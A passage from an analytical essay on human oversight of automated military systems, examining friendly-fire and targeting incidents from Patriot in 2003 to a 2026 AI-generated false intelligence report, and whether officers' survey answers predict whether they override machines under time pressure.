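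The manual also told crews that if an aircraft did not answer correctly and time was short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Crews following this rule would assume that an aircraft with a failed transponder was an enemy if they had little time.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. Its crews can identify tracks by hand or let the software do it. Kahn and colleagues explain that crews also choose between two engagement modes. In semi-automatic mode (human in the loop), the system ranks the threats and an operator decides whether to fire. In automatic mode (human on the loop), the system fires at any target that meets set conditions unless an operator stops it. Aegis offers almost the same choice, but Army guidance from 2002 made automatic mode Patriot's default because ballistic missiles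 leave operators so little time.

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait in March 2003. Its transponder had probably failed, and Patriot classified it as a radar-homing missile heading for the battery. The crew queried the aircraft, got no reply and fired. According to the British board of inquiry, they had about a minute to decide and lacked much of their communications equipment, so they could not see the wider air picture that might have exposed the error. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

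A Patriot radar then locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it. Nobody was hurt. On 2 April, the Patriot system showed a ballistic missile where there was none, and a battery fired missiles in response, destroying a US Navy F/A-18. Scharre has written that a commander had ordered the launchers to "ready" without intending to fire, but the system was in automatic mode. If so, the crew lost the chance to refuse the machine's recommendation because they had misunderstood which mode the system was in.

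These errors were rare per flight but common per engagement. In its 2005 review, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of ballistic missiles. Two shootdowns in that many flights is an error rate of roughly one in 20,000. But because there were so few real missiles, friendly aircraft made up two of the 11 targets engaged, or 18%. The crews had good reason to doubt any single warning, much as a missile-warning crew does in peacetime.

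Their training encouraged the opposite. Kahn and colleagues quote a description of operators biased toward "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Critics said the training relied on rote drills and gave crews little practice at judgment. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War probably added to crews' confidence in the system, although analysts have disputed how many missiles it hit in that war. The Defense Science Board also blamed the displays, the software and the Army's preference for automatic operation, which it found unsuited to airspace with many friendly aircraft.

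In some of these incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the wrong target. A researcher quoted by Kahn and colleagues calls this "an unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". The description fits what the crews did, but it makes the choice sound more personal than it was. Their army had told them to trust the system, and with a minute to decide and no second source of information, they had little basis for overriding it.

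### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at a US Navy jet about to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser was in charge of air defence for the carrier's strike group. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means speaking up about an error and insisting until someone deals with it.

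American jets had attacked Houthi forces in Yemen that evening, and the Houthis responded with drones and missiles sooner than the Navy expected. Commanders switched some strike jets to air defence. Justin Hodges, captain of the cruiser Gettysburg, was surprised enough to call his superiors about it, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). People on the cruiser later came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed.

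Several systems should have corrected them. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and Marine Corps Times describe what investigators found about each.

| System | What it should have provided | Its condition that night |
|---|---|---|
| Identification friend or foe (IFF) | A coded reply from any friendly aircraft | Faulty on and off during the deployment |
| Link 16, a data network | The position and identity that each aircraft reports | Down for about three hours that evening, and degraded for weeks |
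| The cruiser's main radar | A continuous track of each aircraft | Coverage reduced while a helicopter landed, until shortly before the shots |
| E-2D Hawkeye radar plane | A view from above | Trouble with its radar |

Two F/A-18 Super Hornets approaching the carrier appeared as "unknown", and the cruiser's crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The first jet's crew watched the cruiser's missile rise and thought it was chasing a drone. They ejected when it turned towards them, and both survived. A helicopter commander who saw the missile told investigators there had been no warning, according to Business Insider.

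The strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what others had labelled a missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Within about a minute of the first launch, the cruiser Gettysburg fired at a second Super Hornet. Its pilot switched on the afterburners and kept flying, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind. The cruiser targeted a third jet but did not fire. Public accounts do not establish whether the radio call came before the second launch. The battle watch captain, who oversaw the fight for the admiral, did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

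### Why investigators blamed the captain

Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports that investigators called Hodges's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They judged it against all the information available to him, not just what he believed at the time. He had lost a clear grasp of the situation, and his team could not help him regain it. The investigators accepted that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him. But they thought he could have understood and reduced the risks from faulty equipment and a crew that was not proficient enough.

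The fault in the IFF system was especially dangerous because the people on watch did not know about it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an unidentified track is ten times as likely to be a friendly jet as a missile. A missile never answers an IFF query, and a friendly jet fails to answer 1% of the time when the equipment works. Silence then multiplies the odds of a missile by 100, from 1:10 to 10:1. If the fault raises the failure rate to 30%, silence multiplies the odds by only 3.3, and the track is still three times as likely to be friendly. Officers who thought the system was working would have been far too sure that they were under attack.

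Investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s* adds that investigators faulted people up and down the chain of command for relying too heavily on information from the ship's technology. This is automation bias, though the crew treated a missing reply as evidence rather than following a wrong recommendation to shoot.

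The missile system might have prevented the shots on its own if it had been working properly. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, writes in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that the system automatically queries a target before firing and will not fire if it receives a valid friendly reply. By his account, several people also had evidence that the jet was friendly. One operator had received a valid reply before the helicopter landed. Another recognised the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report this, but the message got stuck in the computer. A woman on the carrier said over the air-defence radio that the aircraft was friendly, but not forcefully enough for anyone to act on it.

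Eyer wrote before the Navy released its investigation and relied on unnamed sources. The published findings support his account of the failing IFF and the reduced radar coverage, but heavy redactions make it hard to check what he says about individual operators. If he is right, two people on the cruiser had grounds to object but were not heard, one of them because of the ship's software.

Investigators agreed that the group as a whole could have prevented the shootdown, writing that watchstanders, the people on duty at the consoles, "possessed sufficient information and the time required" to do so. They also found that the strike group's admiral should have stopped the shot at the second aircraft. Eyer explains that such an admiral commands "by negation", meaning that subordinates act on their own authority unless the admiral says no. The arrangement resembles a human on the loop, with a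 ship's captain in place of the machine. Nothing interrupted the captain's decisions when the admiral's staff hesitated.

Some of the causes were outside the strike group. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the others, according to TWZ, and naval officials told reporters that the software problem between Aegis and IFF affected ships across the fleet. The Navy has since spent over $55 million on such faults. Eyer claims that the cruiser's software arrived with known faults that nobody had told the crew about. A captain can allow for a system he knows is unreliable, but training in scepticism would not have told him which of his many systems to doubt.

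### Lavender's targets in Gaza

In targeting, time pressure often comes from the number of recommendations. In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine published an account of Lavender, software that the Israeli military used to identify suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was a man.

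The officers said the military had checked a sample of several hundred names, judged about 90% of them correct, and then approved the list for wide use. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, repeats the magazine's report that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" and presents it as an example of relying too much on AI.

If this account is right, an officer working without a break could approve 180 names in an hour, of which about 18 would be wrong. Checking for a man's voice would catch the software's mistake only if it had marked a woman, not if it had marked a man with the same name as a fighter or a police officer whose phone records resembled a fighter's. With this check, even fully alert officers who were suspicious of the software would have missed most errors.

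According to the account, commanders knew of the 10% error rate and accepted it before any officer looked at a name. An officer who approved a wrong name after 20 seconds may have shown automation bias, but may also have been doing what the procedure required.

The Israeli military disputed the report. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one, and described the system as a database for comparing intelligence sources. It also said that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it was lawful. Some officers may have done much less than the rules required, and practice may have varied between units. But outsiders cannot question the magazine's sources, and the military has not released records of how long the checks took or how many targets its analysts rejected. The 20-second figure is therefore the testimony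 of a few participants, not a measured average.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war in early 2026, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating reports that the likely cause was outdated data in a targeting system. Questions remain about the role of Maven, Palantir's command-and-control system, which the US military uses to combine intelligence and manage targets.

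US forces struck 1,000 targets that day, an average of one every 86 seconds, with Maven helping to coordinate the attacks. This rate suggests that a commander could have given few of the targets personal attention on the day. It does not show how long each decision took, because many teams worked in parallel and could have prepared targets well before the war.

More time might not have helped an officer who was checking against the same data. If a database still listed a building as military, it would have agreed with the recommendation. As in the calculation for two sensors with a shared fault, a second check adds little if it repeats the first one's mistake. The officer would have needed independent evidence, such as a recent picture of children in the yard. Public accounts do not say who reviewed this target, what they saw or whether anyone objected.

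Palantir responded with changes to Maven that prompt it to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. This could catch an outdated entry if newer information is already in the system. However, it moves part of the check from people to software, and an officer who knows that Maven has reviewed the intelligence twice may feel less need to review it. The benefit also depends on whether the second review uses new sources or only the old ones.

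### The Chinese ship

Later that spring, a human check did stop an operation based on false intelligence from AI. CNN reporters Lillis and Cohen (2026) wrote in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that a report had circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) relays CNN's report that an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as an official intelligence report and sent it out. US forces prepared to intercept the ship.

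Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that the analyst had used an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that commanders then called off the operation. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

All of this comes from anonymous sources. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes passages from CNN in which four sources describe plans to intercept the ship. Two of them say armed personnel were preparing to board, and two say military aircraft were in the air. Only one source calls the report "entirely false" and says that it "almost started a war". Neither the Pentagon nor the commands that journalists contacted had confirmed the account when the stories appeared.

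Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias. The analyst seems to have trusted the chatbot too much, but we do not know what checks the analyst made or whether the manifest was ambiguous. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed the war games on nuclear command, told Keating that bad intelligence officers had always failed to explain where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while knowing less about its sources.

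The officers who received the report could not deliberately override an AI system, because they had no indication that one was involved. The report's familiar format gave them less reason to doubt it than a chatbot's answer on a screen would have. They found the error by asking how someone had reached the conclusion, which is a useful question about any intelligence report.

Unlike the crews of Vincennes and Gettysburg, the officials could examine the evidence without risking a missile strike, because a cargo ship poses no immediate threat to the force preparing to board it. They still checked the evidence only after forces had begun to move, as happened in the nuclear alert of June 1980.

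### What kind of error each case was

| Case | What the machine got right or wrong | What people did | Time and means to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Measured the flight correctly | Misread or misreported the data | Under four minutes, with the correct altitude on a small display |
| Patriot and the Tornado | Classified a jet as a missile | Followed it | About a minute, and little other information |
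| Patriot and the F/A-18 | Showed a missile that did not exist | Let it fire, perhaps by accident | Unclear |
| Gettysburg | Failed to show jets as friendly | Took missing data as a sign of an enemy | Enough of both, according to investigators |
| Lavender, by the officers' account | Marked the wrong person about one time in ten | Approved most names | About 20 seconds, and a check that missed most errors |
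| Minab | Probably used outdated data | Carried out the strike | Unknown |
| Chinese ship | Misidentified the cargo | Analyst accepted it; officials later caught it | Enough, though they checked late |

None of these is a clear case of someone knowingly rejecting a correct recommendation. Vincennes comes closest, but its crew had accurate numbers in front of them, not a recommendation to hold fire. On Gettysburg, the operator who recognised the jet's radar had correct information from a machine, but the captain acted without it. On both ships, part of the problem was communication, because someone knew, or could have known, what the captain did not.

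Investigated cases are poor evidence that officers follow wrong machines more often than they reject correct ones, because wrongful refusals to fire are less likely to be investigated. A false shootdown usually leaves wreckage and a reason to investigate. An officer who wrongly refuses to fire at an incoming missile may lose the ship, and investigators would then look for algorithm aversion. But if the missile misses, the refusal may go unnoticed.

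### Why the inquiries cannot give an override rate

An override rate is the share of a machine's wrong outputs that people rejected. Inquiries after a disaster rarely provide either count needed to calculate it. They begin because someone failed to catch an error, so a rate calculated from them would be near zero even if officers caught nearly every error.

Suppose that a system makes E serious errors, and its operators catch a share c of them. The number of disasters is:

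D = E × (1 − c)

Ten disasters could come from 20 errors of which operators caught half, or from 1,000 errors of which they caught 99%, and investigators could write the same reports in both cases. Calculating the catch rate, c, requires the total number of errors, E, including those corrected before they did any harm. The record of nuclear false alarms has the opposite bias, because nearly all the known cases ended well.

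Luck also affects which errors become disasters. In February 2024 a German warship in the Red Sea mistakenly fired at an American Reaper drone, but the missiles never reached it because the ship's radar malfunctioned, according to Business Insider. The crew had failed to identify a friendly aircraft, as Gettysburg's crew did ten months later. Nobody overrode anything, but the German case would look like a success if we counted only wrecked aircraft. Gettysburg's third target is also hard to classify. If an officer realised that the jet was friendly and held fire, it was a correct override, but published accounts do not explain why the ship did not shoot.

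An inquiry may also make the error look easier to catch than it was. Gettysburg's investigators knew that the jets were friendly, so they could pick out the reports that should have warned the captain. On other nights, similar reports may have been wrong, and a captain who stopped for every one might have let a missile through. The Houthis had tried to attack naval forces in the area more than 200 times since October 2023. Judging how strong the warnings were would require knowing how often crews received similar ones when the threat was real.

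Inquiries assign responsibility as well as explain events, which affects what witnesses say and what the public sees. An operator who admits he had doubts may have to explain why he stayed silent, whereas one who says the display was convincing shares the blame with its designers. The Navy did not name the people it held responsible for the Gettysburg shootdown or say how it had punished them. Hodges left his post in January 2025, before the findings were public. U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) describes this as a handover, but Marine Corps Times says he was relieved.

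Armed forces have some of the data they would need to calculate how often wrong classifications are corrected before anyone fires. Aegis recorded its sensor data in 1988, and more than 30 American surface warships had taken part in sustained combat by the time the Navy released the Gettysburg report. Analysts could take every track that the system or its crew had classified as hostile, establish what it was, and count how often someone reversed a wrong classification before firing. They would also have to count the real threats that crews wrongly dismissed. For software such as Maven or Lavender, they would need a log of every proposed target, the time spent reviewing it and the reason for any refusal. No armed force has published such a count for any of these systems.

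## Whether survey answers predict action under time pressure

Researchers could test directly whether survey answers predict action by asking officers if they would override a weapon or warning system, then watching the same officers when a real or simulated system makes a mistake. No such study appears to have been published, although armed forces may have run one privately. At West Point, Kahn and colleagues found no clear link between people's beliefs about AI and their behaviour, but they tested cadets rather than officers.

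Less direct evidence is easier to find. Psychologists have compared people's intentions with their actions, and aviation researchers have radar records of airline pilots who had seconds to follow an automated instruction.

### Army pilots in a simulator

The closest match is *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a study of 17 US Army pilots from the Army's Aeromedical Research Laboratory. US Army pilots are commissioned or warrant officers. Those in the study averaged about 2,200 flight hours. They first filled in a questionnaire on their general tendency to trust automation. Each then completed four simulator sessions of about five minutes, in which they had to track a target, manage resources, monitor systems and handle communications at the same time.

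Automation could take over any of the four tasks. Pilots could switch it on unprompted or in response to a prompt that appeared when performance on a task dipped. After each session, they rated their trust in the automation they had just used.

Neither trust rating predicted how long the pilots left the automation on, how often they switched it on unprompted, or whether they accepted a prompt. They also used it about as much when it was 70% reliable as when it was 90% reliable. Workload was a better predictor. The pilots rated it at 20.8 on average when they accepted a prompt and 15.9 when they did not. So a pilot might behave differently when busy, even with the same trust rating.

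Ranes and colleagues conclude that self-reported trust is not enough to predict how pilots use automation. But with 17 people, they could have missed a fairly strong link, because even a measured correlation of zero would be statistically compatible with a true correlation of nearly 0.5. The experiment also measured whether pilots used the automation, not whether they rejected its errors, so a pilot who left it on and watched it closely would count as relying on it. None of theِ participants had to decide whether to fire.

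The same laboratory also measured how much 22 drone operators trusted and used a hypothetical target-identification system. The researchers were testing a way to raise and lower trust by changing the system's reliability, not whether an operator's earlier answer predicts a later override.

### How much a correlation tells a commander

Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected correlations from experiments that measured both reported trust in automation and reliance on it. The average correlation was 0.15, where 0 means that trust does not predict reliance and 1 means that it predicts reliance perfectly. By the usual measure, differences in trust accounted for about 2% of the differences in reliance.

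A yes-or-no example makes such numbers easier to picture. Suppose that half of a group of officers say they would override a certain kind of error, and that half of the group later do. If r is the correlation between answer and action, the share of those who said yes and then overrode is:

(1 + r) ÷ 2

The share among those who said no is (1 − r) ÷ 2.

| Correlation | Of those who said yes, share who overrode | Of those who said no, share who overrode |
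|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.15 | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 35% |
| 0.53 | 76.5% | 23.5% |

With a correlation of 0.3 between survey answers and action, a commander who staffed a warning crew only with officers who said they would override would raise the override rate from 50% to 65%. That is a useful improvement, but about a third of the crew would still let the error through.

Real answers are unlikely to split evenly, because the profession expects officers to favour human judgment. Suppose that 90% say they would override, half actually do, and the correlation is again 0.3. Then 55% of those who said yes override, compared with 5% of those who said no. The rare answer that an officer would follow the machine is therefore a strong predictor of what she will do, while the common answer that she would override it is barely better than a coin toss.

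The figures behind Patton's average also vary widely, from −0.23 to 0.71, and the highest came from an experiment with six people. Some of the experiments involved warnings and others switching a system on, so there may be no single true value. The journal version, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), concludes that more trusting people do not necessarily depend on automation more.

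Trust may be a better guide to how closely people watch a machine. In the studies that tracked eye movements, people who trusted the automation more tended to look at it less, with an average correlation of −0.31. This would matter for an officer whose job is to notice errors, but the figure rests on three correlations from two experiments with 41 participants in total.

Patton's own experiments suggest that surveys should ask officers about their confidence in themselves as well as their trust in the machine, but most ask only about the machine. In one experiment, participants looked for hostile ships and could choose whether to use an automated aid. They used it more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in themselves. An officer who trusts the radar moderately but doubts her own reading of it may therefore defer more than a colleague who trusts the radar highly and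 himself even more.

A correlation can also understate a nonlinear relationship. Horowitz and Kahn found a curved relationship between the public's general trust in AI and how often they switched to an AI's answer. People with the least trust were more likely to reject the advice, and the algorithm's stated quality mattered less to them. Asking about trust might therefore identify the few people who would reject almost any machine's advice, without distinguishing among the rest.

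### From intending to doing

Intentions predict behaviour better than trust predicts reliance. McDermott (2016) cites the psychologist Paschal Sheeran's 2002 synthesis of earlier research, which found an average correlation of 0.53 between intention and behaviour. Intentions accounted for 28% of the differences in behaviour across many kinds of activity. This is a reason to ask officers what they would do in a specific case rather than how far they trust a system.

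However, the correlation doesn't show that the intention caused the behaviour. People who already exercise tend to say they will exercise, and habit may explain both the answer and the exercise. Webb and Sheeran therefore gathered 47 experiments in which researchers had strengthened some people's intentions and compared their later behaviour with that of a control group (*Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change* (2006)).

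The treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36. If both measures follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention than 75% of the control group, but did more of the behaviour than only 64%. A later meta-analysis by Rhodes and Dickau found an even weaker effect for physical activity. In their review *The Intention-Behavior Gap*, Sheeran and Webb warn that how well a variable predicts behaviour does not show how much changing it would change behaviour. Conner and Norman also treat prediction and change as separate questions in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*.

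The difference matters when an armed force judges a course on AI. If officers leave the course much more determined to question the machine, the experiments suggest that their behaviour will probably change in the same direction, but by less than their answers do.

Prestwich (2015) describes a way to find where intentions fail by dividing people according to whether they intended to act and whether they acted. A survey of officers would be wrong about those who said they would override and did not, and about those who said they would not and did. Only the first group would leave a commander with fewer overrides than the survey predicted. A single correlation between answers and actions does not distinguish the two groups.

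Much of this research is about health, where a person who intends to exercise but fails on Monday can try again on Tuesday. An officer may have only one chance to override, lasting a minute, in a situation she has never faced. The figure of 0.53 therefore probably overstates how well officers' survey answers predict whether they will override.

### People who expected to refuse

Forecasts of how people will act can be wrong about almost everyone when the pressure to go along is strong. In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give another person an electric shock for each wrong answer in a memory test. The shocks rose in 30 steps from 15 to 450 volts. They were fake, but nearly all the volunteers believed they were real. If a volunteer hesitated, the experimenter urged them on with up to four set phrases, the last of which was "You have no other choice, you must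 go on."

Milgram described his obedience experiment in detail to 14 psychology students at Yale and asked how many of 100 Americans would continue to the highest shock. Their average answer was 1.2, and none answered more than 3. Milgram (1963) reports that 26 of the 40 volunteers did so, and that nobody stopped before 300 volts. *The Perils of Obedience* reports that psychiatrists also underestimated obedience in a version where the victim demanded to be let out. They expected about one person in a thousand to give the highest shock, and 25 of 40 did.

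People are even more optimistic about themselves than about others. In *Milgram shock-study imaginal replication* (Mazzocco and Reitler, 2025), 414 adults read a vivid first-person account of Milgram's experiment. ScienceBlog reports that they expected to stop at about the 7th of the 30 steps and thought the average person would stop at about the 12th. Half of them had learned beforehand that 65% of the original volunteers went to the last step, but they underestimated how far they themselves would go just as the others did. Telling officers about automation bias may therefore do little to improve their predictions about themselves.

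In 2025, Grzyb and colleagues found levels of obedience close to Milgram's, even though attitudes to authority have changed since the 1960s. *Replicating Milgram* (Burger, 2009) had earlier examined whether obedience had fallen as those attitudes changed.

A milder experiment in Amsterdam allowed a fairer comparison, because one group of students predicted how they would act in the situation another group faced. A stern experimenter told 149 students about a study of sensory deprivation in which earlier participants had panicked and some had hallucinated. He asked each student to write an enthusiastic statement to persuade friends to take part, without mentioning the harm. Forms for reporting him to an ethics committee lay in the next room. Another 138 students read a detailed description of the situation and said what they and the average student would do.

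| | Comply | Refuse | Report the experimenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' predictions about themselves | 3.6% | 31.9% | 64.5% |
| Their predictions about the average student | 18.8% | 43.9% | 37.3% |
| What students did | 76.5% | 14.1% | 9.4% |

Nine of the 14 students who reported the experimenter had written the statement anyway. Including them, about 83% of the participants did what he asked. Measures of six broad personality traits did not distinguish those who obeyed from those who refused or reported him.

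Time pressure cannot explain much of this gap. The experimenter left each student alone for three minutes before the task and for another seven during it. Milgram did note that subjects in his own experiment had little time to reflect, but he listed this as a source of tension. An authority who expects compliance seems to be enough to make people's predictions wrong, even when those being tested have time to think.

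Both experiments involved obeying a person, so they apply best when overriding the system also means defying someone, as it would for a battery commander whose superiors have ordered her to trust it. They apply less well to an officer alone at a screen with standing orders to doubt the system, who might find it easier to refuse than to comply.

### When survey choices matched real votes

Survey choices sometimes match real ones. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on whether to grant citizenship to individual immigrants. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant's age, sex, education, origin, language skills and integration, and voted in secret. In 2014, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto asked 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities to decide on invented applicants with the same kinds of characteristics (*Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments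 against real-world behavior*, 2015).

In the real referendums, applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. Survey respondents had reason to hide such a preference, but in the design that showed two applicants side by side, the estimated effects of applicants' characteristics were on average within about two percentage points of their effects in the referendums.

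The result supports conjoint experiments such as Lushenko's survey of American officers, with two reservations. First, his officers rated one system at a time, while the Swiss survey was most accurate when it presented pairs, and Hainmueller and colleagues found that small differences in design affected accuracy. Second, they compared the reasons behind choices across a whole population and did not link any respondent's answers to that person's own votes, so the averages could match closely even if many individuals voted differently from how they answered.

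Answers to a similar survey about imaginary job applicants did not correspond well with the results of a field experiment on real hiring. Removing respondents who had made little effort or given socially desirable answers did not solve the problem.

The Swiss respondents had an easier task than Milgram's forecasters. They made the same choice as the voters, with the same information, and did not have to imagine an unfamiliar situation. The real vote was also much like answering a survey, except that it had consequences. Voters had time to read the leaflet, no one stood over them or asked them to justify a refusal, and they could reject an applicant without acting against a machine or a commander.

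Some military decisions resemble the Swiss votes. A planner who chooses between two decision support systems, or reviews a proposed target over several hours, works from a written description as a survey respondent does, so her survey answers could predict her choices quite well. A watch officer whose captain wants a decision within 20 seconds about a contact with a silent transponder is in a situation closer to that of Milgram's volunteers.

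### Airline pilots with seconds to obey

Civil aviation has the best field data on people who must accept or reject a machine's instruction within seconds. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft and, if a collision looks possible, issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb, descend or otherwise change vertical speed. Crews should normally follow it, although American guidance allows exceptions, such as when a pilot can clearly see the other aircraft or believes obeying would be dangerous.

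*What's Going On Up There*, by Drozdowski and Michalski, uses radar recordings from nine million flight hours over Europe. Pilots followed only 38% of the advisories from TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, and in 58% of cases they did not follow the advisory or flew the opposite way. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from the international federation of air traffic controllers (IFATCA), puts flights in the opposite direction alone at 34%. American radar data also show that pilots often did not comply, with one estimate putting compliance at 41% for orders to climb and 59% for orders to descend.

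Some of the pilots were slow rather than defiant. Compliance was markedly better 12 seconds after the advisory, though pilots were still flying almost a third of the advisories incorrectly. Researchers would therefore class some pilots as rejecting the machine if they measured compliance early, but as following it if they measured later. The same problem would arise with an air-defence officer who decides to stop a shot just after the missile has left.

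None of this shows how many pilots were wrong to disobey. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, the summary, says the study did not look into their reasons, and some crews may have had the other aircraft in sight. But legitimate exceptions seem unlikely to explain why a third of the manoeuvres went in the opposite direction. The full report, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (2022), concludes that pilots often do not fly the advisories correctly.

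Airline pilots did better in a simulator. For *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) had them fly in busy traffic towards Dallas-Fort Worth and urged them to use their best judgment. The pilots complied fully in 68% of runs. A training programme improved compliance, but changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. When the aircraft could carry out the advisory automatically, full compliance rose overall but fell sharply when the aircraft had to climb through the other's altitude. The pilots may have taken over because that manoeuvre looks as if it would cause a collision.

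The pilots in these studies were not asked beforehand what they would do, so the studies cannot give a correlation between answers and actions. But the rule is simple and well known, so most pilots would presumably have said they would follow an advisory. If so, a survey would have predicted the European radar results very badly.

The error would also have been the opposite of the one that worries critics of military AI, because airline pilots rejected a machine that they should usually have obeyed. So a survey in which officers promise to keep control could be wrong in either direction, because they may let the machine's mistakes through or overrule it when it is right.

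An air force could study automatic ground-collision avoidance as a closer parallel to automated force decisions. The system pulls a fighter out of a dive if the pilot does not, and the pilot can cancel the manoeuvre, much as an officer on the loop can cancel an automated attack. To test whether survey answers predict action, researchers would have to match each pilot's earlier answers about the system with records of what that pilot did when it activated.

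### What a deadline changes

A person answering a survey can weigh the evidence and the consequences. An officer with a few seconds left is less able to do this, and her decision may depend instead on what she did in the last hundred drills, her orders, what the display shows first, and what happens if she does nothing. A survey predicts her action poorly if these influences differ from the considerations that shaped her answer.

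Suppose a machine chooses wrong targets. Half of the officers on duty would reject them if they had time, half would accept them, and half of each group run out of time before acting. With a human in the loop, the weapon fires only if the officer approves, so 75% of the wrong shots are never fired. With a human on the loop, the weapon fires unless the officer objects, so officers stop 25%. An honest survey would give the same result in both cases, with half of the officers saying they would reject the targets. To forecast how many wrong shots would be stopped, an analyst would also need to know the weapon's mode and how often officers run out of time.

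Orders can make an officer's survey answers useless for predicting what he will do. At Strategic Air Command in June 1980, the duty officer's orders predicted whether the bombers started their engines better than any survey of his opinions would have.

Time pressure need not weaken prediction. If officers have drilled an action until it is automatic, haste may make them more consistent because they have no time to reconsider. A survey would then predict their actions well if their answers reflected the drill. An officer who has dismissed ten false tracks in a simulator can answer from memory, while one who has never seen a false track has to guess, even when answering sincerely.

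Training could build that link by attaching the intention to a cue, such as "If the computer reports missiles and the radars show none, I report low confidence." Psychologists call such a plan an *implementation intention*. With one, the officer does not have to decide during the alarm when to start doubting. But the plan works only for errors that produce the cue. A fault that fed false data to both the computer and the radar display would not trigger it.

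Drill can also teach the wrong response, as it apparently did for the Patriot crews, and officers' stated willingness to question the machine then reveals less about what they will do. Training can make survey answers better predictors of good overrides only if officers practise cases in which the machine is wrong and cases in which it is right but looks wrong.

Pilots may get the least practice with the rare advisories that need it most. According to *TCAS RA Survey*, they train for the less common and more demanding advisories only about 30% of the time. About 5% of pilots involved in events where a crew did not follow an advisory reported no TCAS training in the previous five years. Most of the others had therefore received some training, so occasional training alone was not enough to ensure that crews complied.

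### From cadets and civilians to officers

Most of the behavioural evidence comes from people who are not officers. Joshua Kertzer's comparison of elites and the public gives some reason to think officers would respond similarly. Its elite samples included military officers, politicians and civil servants. After correcting for multiple comparisons, he found a significant difference between the two groups' responses in only 19 of 162 cases.

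Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, confirmed the pattern of similar responses among elites and the public but found a weakness in it. Of the 139 experimental treatments left after they excluded placebos and other unsuitable cases, only 28 had a significant effect on the public and only 30 on elites. When a treatment affects neither group, the two look alike even if they think differently.

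The two groups differed significantly in 43% of the cases where the treatment had a significant effect on the public, and in 63% of those where it had one on elites. These shares probably exaggerate the gap, because selecting the largest measured effects in one group also selects those inflated by chance. Guntermann and Lenz consider the numbers too small for strong conclusions. They also found a correlation of 0.87 between the answers of elites and the public in the control groups, so the two groups held similar views when nobody was trying to influence them.

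Kertzer's evidence is about political choices in surveys, so it doesn't show how the two groups act when an alarm sounds. It gives more support for using civilian results to predict the direction of an effect among officers than for using them to predict a rate. If a deadline makes civilians defer to a machine whose answer they see first, it is reasonable to expect officers to do the same. But the share who defer could be quite different, as it was between the West Point cadets and the public.

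A correlation between answers and actions among civilians may not hold among officers either. Officers share a doctrine, so their answers probably vary less than civilians' answers and are less useful for distinguishing one officer from another. If the correlation among civilians is 0.3 and officers' answers vary only half as much, the standard correction for a restricted range puts the correlation among officers at about 0.16. Better training could raise the correlation by making officers' behaviour more consistent.

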